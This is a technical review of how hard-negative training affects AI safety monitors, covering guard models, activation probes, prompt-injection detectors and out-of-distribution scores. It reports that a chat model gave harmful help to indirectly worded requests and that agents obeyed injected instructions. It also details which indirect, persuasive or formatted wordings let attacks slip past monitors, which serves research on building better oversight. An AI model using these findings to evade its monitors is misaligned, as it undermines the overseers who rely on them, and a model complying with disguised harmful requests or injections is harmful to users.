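One common type of network is certain to give misleading confidence far enough from its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and its logits are linear functions of the input within each region.

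Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it outwards in a straight line until it enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. If the rates differ between classes, the gap between the top logit and the rest grows without limit, and the top class's probability approaches 1.

The theorem requires a network that is linear within each region of its input space, such as one built from ordinary, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU units. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider almost certain in a normally trained network. The conclusion then holds for almost every direction, provided that inputs can grow without limit. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded, or to guard models, because they read a fixed vocabulary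 of tokens and their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

A linear probe fits the theorem more closely, although real activations do not grow without limit. If an activation vector keeps growing in one direction, the weighted sum grows with it and the score approaches 0 or 1, unless the probe gives that direction no weight. In the two-feature example, an input that differs only in feature 2 keeps the same score however large feature 2 becomes. After training on hard negatives, that score is 0.0001, so the prediction is confident there too.

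The theorem holds for any choice of training examples, so it still applies to a network trained on hard negatives. In the two-feature example, hard negatives made the problem worse, because the larger weight makes the score approach 0 or 1 faster. Hein and colleagues add that rejecting low-confidence outputs will not catch these inputs, because the network's confidence on them is high. Some classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, avoid the problem. These networks compute their logits from how close the input is to stored training examples, so every class gets nearly the same probability when the input is far from all of them.

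### How hard negatives can help

The argument for hard negatives is that a classifier learns too little from easy ones. As Gutmann and colleagues explain, when two classes are very different, many boundaries separate them about equally well, so the classifier can perform well without learning much about either class. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that such classifiers can be almost perfectly accurate while badly estimating the density ratio, which is how much more likely an input is under one class than the other. In one test, they contrasted a bell curve with another a million times as wide. Their model had only one adjustable number, but after training on 10,000 samples from each curve, that number was still far from the right value. The amount of data needed grew exponentially as the error fell in equal steps.

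An example from biology shows why adding easy data corrects a classifier so slowly. *How to find simple and accurate rules for viral protease cleavage specificities* describes an artificial problem in which a viral enzyme cuts a protein only if the amino acids at five positions meet certain conditions. A rule-extraction method quickly found a rule that covered only two positions and was about 99.7% accurate. It needed 100,000 examples to get close to the full rule, because very few of the negative examples contradicted the short one. If all 20 amino acids were equally common, about one random sequence in 400 would contain the two that the short rule requires, so only about 250 in 100,000 could show that the other positions matter. A researcher could instead choose hard negatives, which here are sequences that satisfy the short rule but that the enzyme does not cut.

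Hard negatives can also remove a shortcut from a monitor. Suppose one feature records alarming words and another records a request for usable help with an attack. If every harmful training example has both and every harmless one has neither, the two features predict the label equally well. Training might give each a weight of 4, with a bias of −4. A politely worded attack with no alarming words then scores 0.5, and so does a harmless question with alarming words. After the developer adds harmless questions with alarming words to the training data, a weight of 0 on the words and 8 on the request, with the same bias, fits the data well. The polite attack now scores 0.98 and the harmless question 0.02.

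Here hard negatives helped the monitor flag an unfamiliar attack because they shifted weight to a feature that the attack shares with familiar ones. In the factory example, the deciding feature was absent from the training data, so hard negatives could not shift weight to it. Although the monitor generalises to the polite attack, it does not mark it as unfamiliar, since it gives it a score of 0.98, the same as for an ordinary attack.

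Hard negatives can also remove one shortcut while leaving another in place. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) examines networks trained to tell matching pairs of examples from non-matching ones. The choice of pairs changed which features the networks learned, but the networks still tended to use some useful features and ignore others. Unlike these networks, a probe reads fixed activations, so hard negatives can change only how it combines them. In a guard model, they can also change the features.

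Hard negatives don't necessarily make a monitor more confident either. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) considers two bell curves centred at m and −m, for which the correct logistic weight is 2m. With few samples, those from one curve may not overlap with those from the other. Any increase in the weight then lowers the loss, so the weight grows towards infinity and the scores become far too extreme. Hard negatives that overlap with the harmful examples would stop this growth, because the loss on some of them would keep rising as the weight grew.

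A classifier trained only on close cases may be inaccurate on inputs unlike its training data. Rhodes and colleagues proposed bridging two distant distributions with a chain of intermediate ones, training a classifier on each neighbouring pair and combining the results. Srivastava and colleagues tried this on two narrow bell curves with three distributions in between. Each classifier was accurate on its own training data but not on samples from the two original curves, and the combined estimate was also wrong. Rhodes and colleagues had foreseen this mismatch but had not found it a problem in their own experiments. Srivastava's group got better results from one classifier trained on all the distributions at once, including a broad one that overlapped both curves. This suggests training a monitor on both hard negatives and ordinary harmless examples.

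### Evidence from molecular biology

In *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Ursu and colleagues studied how the choice of negative examples affects classifiers that predict the binding of antibodies, the immune proteins that attach to a specific target. In a commentary on the study, *The importance of negative training data for robust antibody binding prediction*, Ta and Stokes (2025) report that this choice affects how well the models generalise, and conclude that harder training can sometimes produce a better model. This supports using hard negatives to improve generalisation, but it doesn't show that they help a model recognise that a molecule is unfamiliar.

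Other binding studies suggest that the gain depends on which negatives the model is later tested on. *NetTCR-2.1* concerns T-cell receptors, which immune cells use to recognise fragments of proteins. One model was trained on artificial negatives, made by pairing receptors with the wrong fragments. It separated true pairs well from other mismatched pairs, but less well from non-binding pairs in a separate published dataset.

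*Benchmarking the negatives* compares ways of generating negatives for predicting where microRNAs, which regulate genes, attach to other RNA molecules. No classifier was more than 82% accurate on test data generated the same way as its training data, which the study interprets as a sign that the negatives closely resembled real interactions. Training on these difficult negatives did not guarantee that a classifier would correctly reject other kinds. One classifier's false-positive rate ranged from 19% to 77% depending on the test set, and almost every classifier had a high rate on at least one. Recall varied much less, partly because the test sets shared their positive examples.

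Relying on near misses can also reduce the variety of negatives a classifier sees. *Modeling TCR‐Epitope Recognition Specificity*, a review of the T-cell work, warns that the few experimentally confirmed non-binders often differ from binders by a single mutation and do not reflect the full range of non-binding pairs. If a monitor's hard negatives are all lightly edited attacks, they could likewise fail to reflect the full range of harmless inputs.

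### What matched negatives remove

Matched negatives, each built as the harmless counterpart of a particular harmful example, are the most controlled kind of hard negative. Their effect on the best logit is easy to see if x is split into the part that the pair shares, s, such as its language and style, and the part that differs, u. The logit is then a sum:

log [ p(s|harmful) / p(s|harmless) ] + log [ p(u|s, harmful) / p(u|s, harmless) ].

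The first term measures whether the style is more common among harmful examples. If every harmful example has a matched negative, each style is equally common in both classes and this term is zero. That removes the kind of shortcut Wang and colleagues found, where probes flagged harmless prompts for being phrased like harmful ones. The second term can still depend on the style, but only where style affects what counts as harmful.

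A monitor that judges content the same way in any style should generalise better, but its score will also reveal less about whether the style is new. Li and colleagues describe the same conflict in image classifiers. Designers want a classifier to give the same answer when an object moves within the picture, but the closer it comes to doing so, the less its output can show that the object has moved. Similarly, matched pairs in English don't train a monitor how to respond to Welsh, and matched pairs in Welsh teach it that the language is irrelevant to harm, so neither set trains the score to rise because a text is in an unfamiliar language.

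## What happened when monitors were trained with hard negatives?

Three studies in 2026 compared the same monitors trained with and without hard negatives. The negatives usually reduced false alarms on harmless inputs written in the same style as the negatives. Their effect on the detection of attacks unlike the training data ranged from a clear gain to an almost complete loss. Much of this variation depended on whether the harmful training examples covered the same writing styles as the harmless ones.

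### How wording sways a guard model

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested whether a monitor's verdict depends on how bluntly a user words a request. Karne collected 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. One version was the original, and a language model wrote the other two. For a request about stealing from an elderly woman, the indirect version asks how a character in a story might quietly exploit an old neighbour's finances, while the blunt version asks for a plan to rob her without being caught. Two other language models checked that the versions asked for the same thing and grew blunter at each step. Human annotators agreed on a sample, but had some trouble telling direct versions from blunt ones.

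Karne then sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. The model gave the requested help at least once for 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. The answers suggest that the indirect requests were not simply milder. For 86% of the requests that the model refused when blunt but answered in a softer version, two separate graders both judged at least one answer harmful as a response to the original request.

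The guard models were weakest on the same requests. With its threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary WildChat prompts, Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the blunt versions and 40% of the indirect ones. It flagged only 26% of the 340 indirect versions that Gemma answered. These misses matter most, because a monitor adds little by catching a request the model would have refused anyway.

To test whether blunt wording itself makes Qwen3Guard flag a request, Karne computed the average difference between the model's activations on blunt and indirect versions of half the requests. Karne then added that difference to the model's activations on the indirect versions of the other half, leaving their text unchanged. This raised the flag rate on the indirect versions that Gemma answered from 26% to 100%. Adding a difference computed from harmless prompts, also rewritten from indirect to blunt, raised it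 to 96%, while adding a random shift of the same size left it at 26%. Qwen3Guard therefore seems to treat blunt wording as evidence of harm whatever the request is about, although Karne ran this test on only one guard model.

### When indirect wording became a sign of safety

A developer might try to correct this by training on more examples, and Karne compared several ways of doing so. Each training set for Qwen3Guard used the same 450 harmful requests. Karne used the remaining 197 for testing, and Gemma answered the indirect versions of 105 of them.

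The table shows recall on those 105 requests and average recall on 24 outside test sets, although 21 are reworded versions of a single benchmark, SORRY-Bench. It also shows false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts reworded to be indirect, and on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. After each training run, Karne reset the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, so a general rise or fall in the monitor's scores can't explain the differences.

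| Training data | Recall, indirect requests | Recall, 24 outside sets | False alarms, indirect prompts | False alarms, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24% | 44% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Original requests, ordinary prompts | 42% | 46% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 4% | 33% | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Requests in three versions, ordinary prompts | 98% | 64% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Requests and harmless prompts in three versions | 89% | 55% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
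| The same, plus OR-Bench | 91% | 44% | about 2% | 8.3% |

OR-Bench is a collection of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake, which makes it a natural source of hard negatives. Karne added 1,350 of its prompts to a training set of the original harmful requests and ordinary harmless prompts. Recall on indirect requests fell from 42% to 4%, compared with 24% for the guard model with no further training. Recall was zero on the outside test sets that use persuasion, such as appeals to authority or expert opinion. The hard negatives also did little to reduce false alarms. The rate on XSTest fell from 13.7% to 9.6%, and the confidence intervals overlap.

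Karne attributes the result to the OR-Bench prompts, which touch on harmful topics in indirect language and are all labeled "safe". Persuasion attacks and many jailbreaks use the same kind of language. The original harmful requests were probably mostly direct, since Gemma answered only 60 of them but 340 of their indirect versions. The guard model could therefore fit its training data by treating indirect language as a sign of safety.

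Measurements of the guard model's activations fit this account. Karne computed a "harm reading" for each request, using the direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts. For the indirect requests that Gemma answered, the average reading was 3.9 standard deviations above that of ordinary prompts when the guard was trained without OR-Bench, and 1.0 above with OR-Bench included. These results come from a single training run and include requests that the guard had trained on, so the exact values deserve little weight.

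The version with OR-Bench also trained for twice as many steps, because it had twice as many examples. But the version in the last row of the table trained for just as many steps and caught 91% of the indirect requests, so the extra training probably didn't cause the collapse.

In the experiment in the last row, Karne added OR-Bench to a training set that already contained indirect requests under both labels. Recall on the held-out indirect requests stayed about the same, at 91% compared with 89%, but average recall on the outside sets fell from 55% to 44%, and recall on the persuasion sets fell from 36% to 4%. The same language model had rewritten both the training and the held-out requests, so the held-out ones were new but written in a familiar style. A developer who tested only on them would have missed the drops in recall elsewhere.

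### Putting each style under both labels

The guard model was then trained on all three versions of each harmful request, with ordinary prompts as the harmless examples. Its recall on indirect harmful requests rose to 98%, but its false alarm rate on indirect harmless prompts also rose, from under 1% to 16%. Indirect wording appeared mainly in the harmful training examples, so the model had learned the opposite shortcut of treating indirect wording as a sign of harm.

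Karne then replaced the ordinary prompts with 450 harmless ones, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. False alarms on indirect prompts fell to 1.1%, but recall also fell by nine percentage points on both the indirect requests and the outside sets. Recall was still much higher than that of the guard model without further training, which caught 24% of the indirect requests and 44% of the outside sets.

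Alarming words remained a problem. The guard model flagged 9.4% of XSTest, and none of its harmless training examples had been chosen to contain such words. Karne therefore added 450 harmless requests that did, again in three versions, which cut the rate to 6.8%. Adding 1,500 instead of 450 didn't reduce it further. A penalty for moving a harmless training example's score away from the original guard model's score brought the rate down to 4.8%. With both changes, recall was 88% on indirect requests and 52% on the outside sets. Recall rose from 69% to 74% on outside jailbreaks but fell from 36% to 23% on the persuasion sets.

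These extra negatives worked only alongside ordinary harmless text. In another version, the only harmless examples were requests with alarming words, so the guard model was trained on no ordinary ones. False alarms on XSTest fell to 0.3%, but the model scored 7% to 11% of ordinary WildChat prompts close to 1. Karne had to raise the threshold to 0.9995 to keep false alarms on ordinary prompts at 1%, and recall on the outside sets fell to 18%.

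The source of the ordinary harmless examples also mattered. Earlier experiments took them from OpenAssistant, another collection of conversations, but still set thresholds on WildChat. Every threshold rose above 0.99, and the guard model trained on the original harmful requests performed worse than it had with no further training.

Karne repeated the main comparisons on Llama Guard 3, an older guard model from Meta. Recall on indirect requests rose from 5% to 99% with the harmful rewrites and to 90% with rewrites under both labels. False alarms on XSTest were a bigger problem, at 30% with rewrites under both labels and 13% after the additional negatives and the penalty. Karne did not repeat the OR-Bench experiment on this model, so the evidence for the worst failure comes from one guard model and one source of hard negatives.

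### Look-alikes from somewhere else

Shire and Kim studied the false alarms that hard negatives are meant to prevent. They trained two small text classifiers, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, to detect prompt injections, then retrained them with 419 security-related hard negatives added to about 27,000 other examples.

Shire and Kim tested each detector on two sets of harmless prompts. They wrote the 600 prompts in the curated set, which included security lessons, discussions of guardrails and harmless role-play. For the second set, they took 872 prompts from three public collections of instructions and conversations, choosing ones that mentioned topics such as security, system prompts or instructions. Two annotators judged whether 200 prompts sampled from the combined sets were harmless, and disagreed on only one.

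| Detector | Curated, before | Curated, after | Public, before | Public, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% | 0.1% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% | 1.2% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

Training with hard negatives nearly eliminated false alarms on the curated prompts but made no measurable difference to DeBERTa's false-alarm rate on the public prompts. DistilBERT's rate on the public prompts fell somewhat, but with only five training runs of each version, the drop could be chance (p = 0.13). DeBERTa's overall false-alarm rate fell from 38% to 18%, so reporting only the combined results would have hidden the lack of measurable improvement on the public prompts.

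More hard negatives of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped. Shire and Kim tried 100, 200, 300 and 419 of them, and false alarms on the public prompts didn't fall steadily for either detector. They didn't try hard negatives from the public collections, which might work much better. So the experiment shows that one set of look-alikes failed to represent another, but it didn't test a broader set.

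Training with hard negatives also made the detectors slightly worse on unfamiliar subjects. Shire and Kim tested them on medical, legal, financial and programming text, half of it containing attacks. DeBERTa's F1 score fell from 0.960 to 0.947 and DistilBERT's from 0.889 to 0.862, while their scores on familiar data barely changed. These scores don't show whether the detectors missed more attacks, raised more false alarms or both.

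The detectors were already confident in their mistakes before they were trained on hard negatives. In one training run, DeBERTa scored 63% of the harmless test prompts at 0.1 or below and 32% at 0.9 or above, leaving only about 5% in between. A system that sent only prompts with middling scores to a reviewer would have caught few of these false alarms.

Temperature scaling made the scores better calibrated but removed no false alarms at the threshold of 0.5. For DeBERTa, the best constant to divide the raw outputs (logits) by was about 2. Dividing by 2 lowers a score of 0.95 (a logit of 2.9) to 0.81 (a logit of about 1.5), which is still well above the threshold. Calibration error on familiar data fell from 0.011 to 0.005, while the false-alarm rate on the harmless test prompts stayed at 38.3%.

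Moving the threshold after scaling wouldn't help either. Scaling keeps the inputs in the same order, so a new threshold can't divide them in any way that wasn't already possible. Shire and Kim had already tried the whole range of thresholds on the unscaled scores. When they required an F1 of at least 0.95 on familiar data, DeBERTa's lowest false-alarm rate on the public prompts averaged 23% across training runs. They tested detectors trained without hard negatives, but scaling preserves the order of inputs for any detector.

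The form of the prompts seems to be part of the problem. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts that contained an explicit instruction, such as telling the model to act as someone, and 25% of the others. The source of the prompts still mattered after Shire and Kim controlled for explicit instructions. DeBERTa flagged 37% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which supplied none of the harmless training examples, compared with 18% from OpenAssistant and 5% from Dolly, which supplied paraphrased examples. An unfamiliar source may have raised scores, though the three collections also differ in other ways.

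### Matched negatives for injection probes

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) came closest to using the ideal matched negative. They worked with AgentDojo, a test environment where an AI agent carries out tasks in simulated banking, office workspace, Slack and travel booking applications. Some of the emails, files and web pages it opens contain an attacker's instructions. Just before the agent acts, a probe reads its activations and should flag the case if the agent has just read such an instruction.

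Researchers usually train these probes on runs that contain an attack, using the other moments in the same runs as harmless examples. A probe can then score well without recognizing the attack itself, because attacks in AgentDojo arrive at predictable moments and lengthen the text that the agent reads. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers describing only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. On applications it hadn't been trained on, it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96 in the usual test, close to the probes' scores.

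They therefore built two kinds of matched negative. A clean twin is the same moment of the same task without the attack. A look-alike keeps the attack's formatting, such as a block that claims to be an important message from the user, but replaces the attacker's request with a harmless notice, for example about a meeting. They also added attacks written as plain text to the harmful examples. Without these, a probe could have learned that only formatted text is dangerous.

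The most relevant results come from tests on new applications. The researchers trained each probe on two of the four applications and tested it on the other two. The figures below are medians over six open models, and those that depend on a threshold use the default of 0.5. The new probes also used a different training method from the standard ones, so the middle column shows results for that method on the usual data.

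| Measure in new applications | Standard probe | New method, usual data | New method, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 70% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| Plain-text attacks flagged | 95% | 89% | 58% |
| AUROC, plain-text attack against twin | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, formatted attack against twin | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

False alarms on clean twins fell from 70% to 6%. The new training method alone lowered the rate to 39%, which is nearly half of the drop. The change in data lowered it from 39% to 6%, but also reduced detection of plain-text attacks from 89% to 58%.

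Detection fell even though the ranking improved, because scores in new applications were lower for both attacks and clean twins. In familiar applications, the probe trained on matched data flagged 96% of plain-text attacks and 17% of clean twins. In new applications, it flagged 58% and 6%. Attacks still tended to score above their twins, but many fell below the 0.5 threshold. A lower threshold would catch some of these attacks but also cause more false alarms.

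Plain-text attacks are also a harsh test, because many of them might not have fooled the agent. Among formatted and other attacks that the agent obeyed, the probe trained on matched data flagged 88% in new applications at the default threshold, compared with 99% for the same method trained on the usual data. But if 1% of the texts that the agent reads contain attacks, the matched-data probe would send about 41,000 of every million texts to a slower second check, compared with 144,000 for the probe trained on the usual data.

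Whether matched negatives appear to help can depend on how the threshold is set. Kale and Vishwanath first set it to flag 1% of normal texts in the training applications. The probe trained on matched data then caught 82% of the attacks that the agent obeyed in new applications, compared with 69% for the same method trained on the usual data. When they instead set the threshold on normal texts from the new application, the probe trained on matched data caught 74% and the one trained on the usual data caught 82%. At a threshold this strict, every probe leaves most clean twins unflagged, so the results hide much of the shortcut that the matched data removes.

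Results also varied widely between the agents' models. With each threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, matched data helped most on Gemma-4-31B, where the probe caught 82% of formatted attacks, compared with 49% when trained the same way on the usual data. On one of the Nemotron models, the probe caught 54% with matched data and 62% with the usual data. On Qwen3.5-9B, both versions caught less than a third.

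### Which negatives cost detection

Kale and Vishwanath also added the parts of their matched data separately, and the look-alikes accounted for most of the lost detection. Adding only the twins cut false alarms on twins in new applications from 39% to 24%, but reduced detection of plain-text attacks from 87% to 76%. Adding only the look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 82% to 14%, but reduced detection of plain-text attacks from 87% to 60%.

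With the threshold set on the training applications, the twins also raised the share of obeyed attacks that the probe caught in new applications from 76% to 91%. The look-alikes left it about the same, at 74%. The twins' gain is the clearest case in these experiments of matched negatives helping a monitor catch attacks in an unfamiliar setting.

The difference probably arises because the two kinds of negative let the probe rely on different cues. A twin contains no injected text, so a probe trained on twins can still react to any text that looks like an instruction to the agent. With look-alikes, the probe has to react to the attacker's actual request. Requests differ between applications, such as a bank transfer in one and a hotel booking in another, so what the probe learns may carry over poorly.

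Adding twins to the training data cut false alarms on twins in familiar applications from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of harmless moments from other points in the conversation cut them only to 45%. When the harmless examples come from different moments, the monitor can still use position in the conversation as a clue.

As in Shire and Kim's experiment, the benefit was smaller on look-alikes built differently from those in training. All the training look-alikes used one attack format. Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other formats, which begin with "TODO" or an imitation of a system message. The probe had seen these two formats only in attacks. In familiar applications, the matched data cut false alarms on them from 92% to 49%, while the rate for the format of the training look-alikes was 11%.

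These effects don't depend on reading activations. When the researchers trained a simple word-counting classifier on the same data, its false alarms on look-alikes in familiar applications fell from 81% to 4%. In new applications, with a threshold set on normal texts from those applications, its detection of obeyed attacks fell from 99% to 87%.

### What removes a shortcut and what creates one

Hard negatives remove a shortcut when they add a feature of the harmful examples to the harmless ones. Clean twins do this for position in the conversation, look-alikes for formatting, and Karne's harmless rewrites for indirect wording. But if they add a feature that the harmful examples lack, they create a shortcut, because that feature then predicts harmlessness. OR-Bench did this with indirect language about sensitive topics.

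In Karne's training sets with rewrites, each harmful request appeared in three versions, and a third of the harmful examples were indirect. Rewriting the harmless prompts in the same way made a third of those indirect too, so indirect wording carried no information about the label. Adding OR-Bench raised the indirect share of the harmless examples to two thirds, if all its prompts count as indirect. By the density-ratio argument, indirect wording alone then halves the odds that a request is harmful. In the training set without rewrites, OR-Bench made up half of the harmless examples and few of the harmful ones were indirect, so indirect wording was much stronger evidence that a request was harmless.

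Shire and Kim's hard negatives may also have created a shortcut. Their 419 examples share a curated style and are all harmless, so a detector could learn that this style is safe. That would explain why false alarms vanished on similar prompts but persisted on the public ones. One could test this by writing attacks in the curated style and checking whether the retrained detectors miss more of them, but Shire and Kim report no such test.

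Harmful training examples can also teach a monitor a false cue. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on two guard models from the company Astroware AI, describes an early version whose translated training prompts were all harmful. The model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-certainty.

The developers responded by translating harmless examples as well, in line with their general approach of matching harmful prompts with harmless ones. They had divided harmful requests into more than 2,400 narrow types and written a harmless counterpart for each. The counterpart keeps the topic and, where possible, the alarming words, but has a legitimate purpose, such as legal analysis, journalism or medical care. When the developers disguised prompts with role-play or unusual encodings, they disguised both the harmful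 and the harmless prompt in a pair, so that the disguise would not predict the label. They also added harmless prompts on everyday subjects, and these make up 17% of the training data.

In the developers' own tests, the smaller model reached an average F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best competing guard model. It flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The report doesn't compare this with a version trained without the counterparts, so it's unclear whether they caused the improvement. Four of the seven benchmarks are the test portions of datasets whose training portions supplied the writing style for HaloGuard's examples, so they are weaker tests of performance on unfamiliar text.

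Putting every language under both labels didn't fully solve the translation problem. The smaller model still flagged 69% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 63% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16% to 23% in the other language groups. Harmless training examples outnumbered harmful ones by more than two to one in both the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, so a simple imbalance between the labels can't explain the false alarms. The developers attribute them to thin coverage of borderline cases in these languages.

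### How far the experiments can be compared

The studies address somewhat different questions. Karne's experiment is the best controlled, because most of its versions change one part of the training data at a time and all have the same false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts. Shire and Kim kept the threshold at 0.5 before and after retraining. They also applied the retrained detectors' thresholds to the original detectors, and false alarms stayed close to their original level, so the improvement on curated prompts came from the training data. Kale and Vishwanath changed the training method, the harmless examples and the harmful examples together, then separated most of the effects.

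The tests also differ. Shire and Kim's main result concerns harmless inputs, so it is little evidence about whether the detectors would miss more attacks. Karne's outside sets contain only harmful prompts, so they measure whether the guard model catches new attacks. The false-alarm figures come from other data. Only Kale and Vishwanath tested attacks and their harmless twins together in new applications. All four sets of results come mostly from test data that researchers built or selected, and none of the attacks were adapted to the monitor.

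### No measurement of unfamiliarity itself

These four studies measure generalisation. None reports an OOD score before and after hard-negative training, so they can't show whether hard negatives make unfamiliar inputs easier or harder to recognise as unfamiliar.

Nothing in these results suggests that harm scores can flag unfamiliar inputs. Without ordinary harmless text in training, Karne's guard model scored up to 11% of ordinary prompts as almost certainly harmful. In new applications, Kale and Vishwanath's probe gave lower scores to both attacks and harmless texts. If unfamiliarity can raise or lower a harm score, neither a high score nor a low one identifies an unfamiliar input. The lower scores are more worrying for oversight, because the probe gave weaker warnings about attacks in unfamiliar applications.

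The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A researcher would train two copies of a monitor, one with hard negatives and one without, and compute the same OOD score for both on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Comparing the two AUROCs would show whether the hard negatives had helped. The unfamiliar inputs should include harmless ones, because otherwise a higher AUROC might only reflect better recognition of harm.

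Hard-negative training could make a guard model better or worse at flagging unfamiliar inputs, because fine-tuning changes the activations from which many OOD scores are computed. Training an activation probe doesn't change the activations it reads, so a score based on their distance from a set of familiar examples changes only if the developer adds the hard negatives to that set. Inputs close to the hard negatives, including any new attacks that resemble them, would then count as more familiar.

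## How do energy and distance scores measure unfamiliarity?

The energy score and Mahalanobis distance are both out-of-distribution (OOD) scores. The energy score uses a monitor's final outputs, while Mahalanobis distance uses the activations that produce them. Developers can compute either for a monitor they have already trained.

### From logits to energy

A classifier with several labels computes one logit per label, written f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on. Liu and colleagues combine them into a single number:

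E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T).

T is a constant called the temperature. Larger values made familiar and unfamiliar images harder to separate, so the group set it to 1. With T at 1, the energy is calculated by raising e to the power of each logit, adding the results, taking the natural logarithm and reversing the sign. The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy is roughly that logit with its sign reversed. A high energy counts as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

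Suppose a guard model's logits are 2 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe". The sum of their exponentials is e² + e⁰ = 8.39, its logarithm is 2.13, and the energy is −2.13. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, divides each exponential by the same sum, so the probability of "unsafe" is 7.39/8.39 = 0.88. With logits of 7 and 5, the probability is still 0.88, but the energy is −7.13.

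The two quantities have a simple relation. If f_max is the largest logit and p_max the largest probability, then

log p_max = f_max + E(x).

In the example, 2 − 2.13 and 7 − 7.13 both equal −0.13, the logarithm of 0.88. The probability depends only on how much larger the top logit is than the others, while the energy also depends on how large the logits are overall. Liu's group argue that this overall size is useful because classifiers tend to give familiar images larger logits. Their classifier labelled the house number with 99% confidence and a familiar image with nearly 100%, but the energies were −7.11 for the house number and −11.19 for the familiar image.

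A theoretical argument also supports the score. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) showed that any classifier's logits can define a probability density over inputs, p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where Z is a constant that makes the total equal 1. Inputs with high energy are improbable under this density. But ordinary training fits only the probability of each label given the input, so it does not ensure that this density matches the data.

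Matching the density doesn't seem to be what makes the energy score work, either. Grathwohl's group trained a classifier to fit the density as well as the labels, but the density separated images in ten familiar categories from images of house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.67. The energy score from Liu's ordinary classifier reached 0.91 on the same task. The comparison is rough because the two networks differed in other ways.

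In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) use "energy score" for an unrelated measure that doesn't involve logits. They train a second network to rebuild a language model's activations from a small number of learned features, then combine the rebuilding error with a measure of how unusual the active features are.

### The energy of a two-label monitor

Adding 5 to both logits, which changes (2, 0) to (7, 5), doesn't change the probabilities. It also doesn't change the cross-entropy loss, which classifiers usually minimise, because that loss depends only on the probability of the correct label. The amount added can differ from input to input, as *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) notes. Two guard models could therefore give identical harm scores on every input while only one of them gave high energies to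 Welsh text. Hard negatives add examples to the same loss, so they constrain the difference between the two logits but don't determine the energy.

Training still changes the energy in practice. Liu and colleagues argue that it lowers the energy of familiar inputs because it raises the logit of the correct label. With two labels, this holds only once the classifier gets the example right, because the loss pushes the two logits by equal amounts in opposite directions. Suppose a hard negative starts with a logit of 2 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe". As training corrects the mistake, the logits pass through (1, 1) and reach (0, 2). The energy rises from −2.13 to −1.69, then returns to −2.13. It falls below that only as the monitor grows more confident. In a real network, training on other examples also moves these logits, so they won't follow this path exactly.

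If both outputs of a two-output activation probe start with zero weights, ordinary gradient training keeps them exact opposites, z/2 and −z/2, where z is the difference between them. The energy is then −log(e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2)), which depends only on the size of z, and therefore only on how confident the probe is.

In the factory example, the request to sabotage a machine had z = 0 before the probe trained on hard negatives and z = −9 afterwards. Its energy would fall from −0.69, the highest possible value, to −4.5. A typical harmful training example would have an energy of −1.55 after the same training, so the unfamiliar sabotage request would look more familiar than an attack the probe had trained on.

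Most probes have only one output, z. This is equivalent to fixing the other logit at 0, so the energy is −log(1 + e^z). This equals log(1 − p), where p is the harm score, so the energy carries the same information as the harm score. Energy is near 0, its maximum, for inputs scored as harmless, and falls as the harm score rises. A detector that flagged high energies would therefore flag ordinary harmless messages and let suspected attacks through. No choice of training data can change this, because the energy depends only on z.

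### Training the energy directly

Liu and colleagues also propose a way to set the energy level. They continue training the classifier on its familiar data together with outliers, which are examples labelled unfamiliar, and add a margin loss to the cross-entropy:

L = average over familiar examples of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + average over outliers of max(0, m_out − E(x))².

L penalizes a familiar example if its energy is above m_in and an outlier if its energy is below m_out. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the best values were −23 for m_in and −5 for m_out. With these values, a familiar image with an energy of −20 contributes 3² = 9, and an outlier with an energy of −7 contributes 2² = 4. A familiar image at −25 and an outlier at −3 contribute nothing. The group multiplied L by 0.1 before adding it to the cross-entropy. The extra training took about six minutes.

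This loss does distinguish (2, 0) from (7, 5). If m_in were −5, a familiar input with logits (2, 0) would add 8.3 to the loss, and one with logits (7, 5) would add nothing. But the monitor needs two outputs that can vary independently. In a single-output probe, low energy means a high harm score, so the loss would push the scores of familiar harmless inputs towards "harmful".

Hard negatives would normally count as familiar examples here, so the margin loss would lower their energy and perhaps that of similar new attacks.

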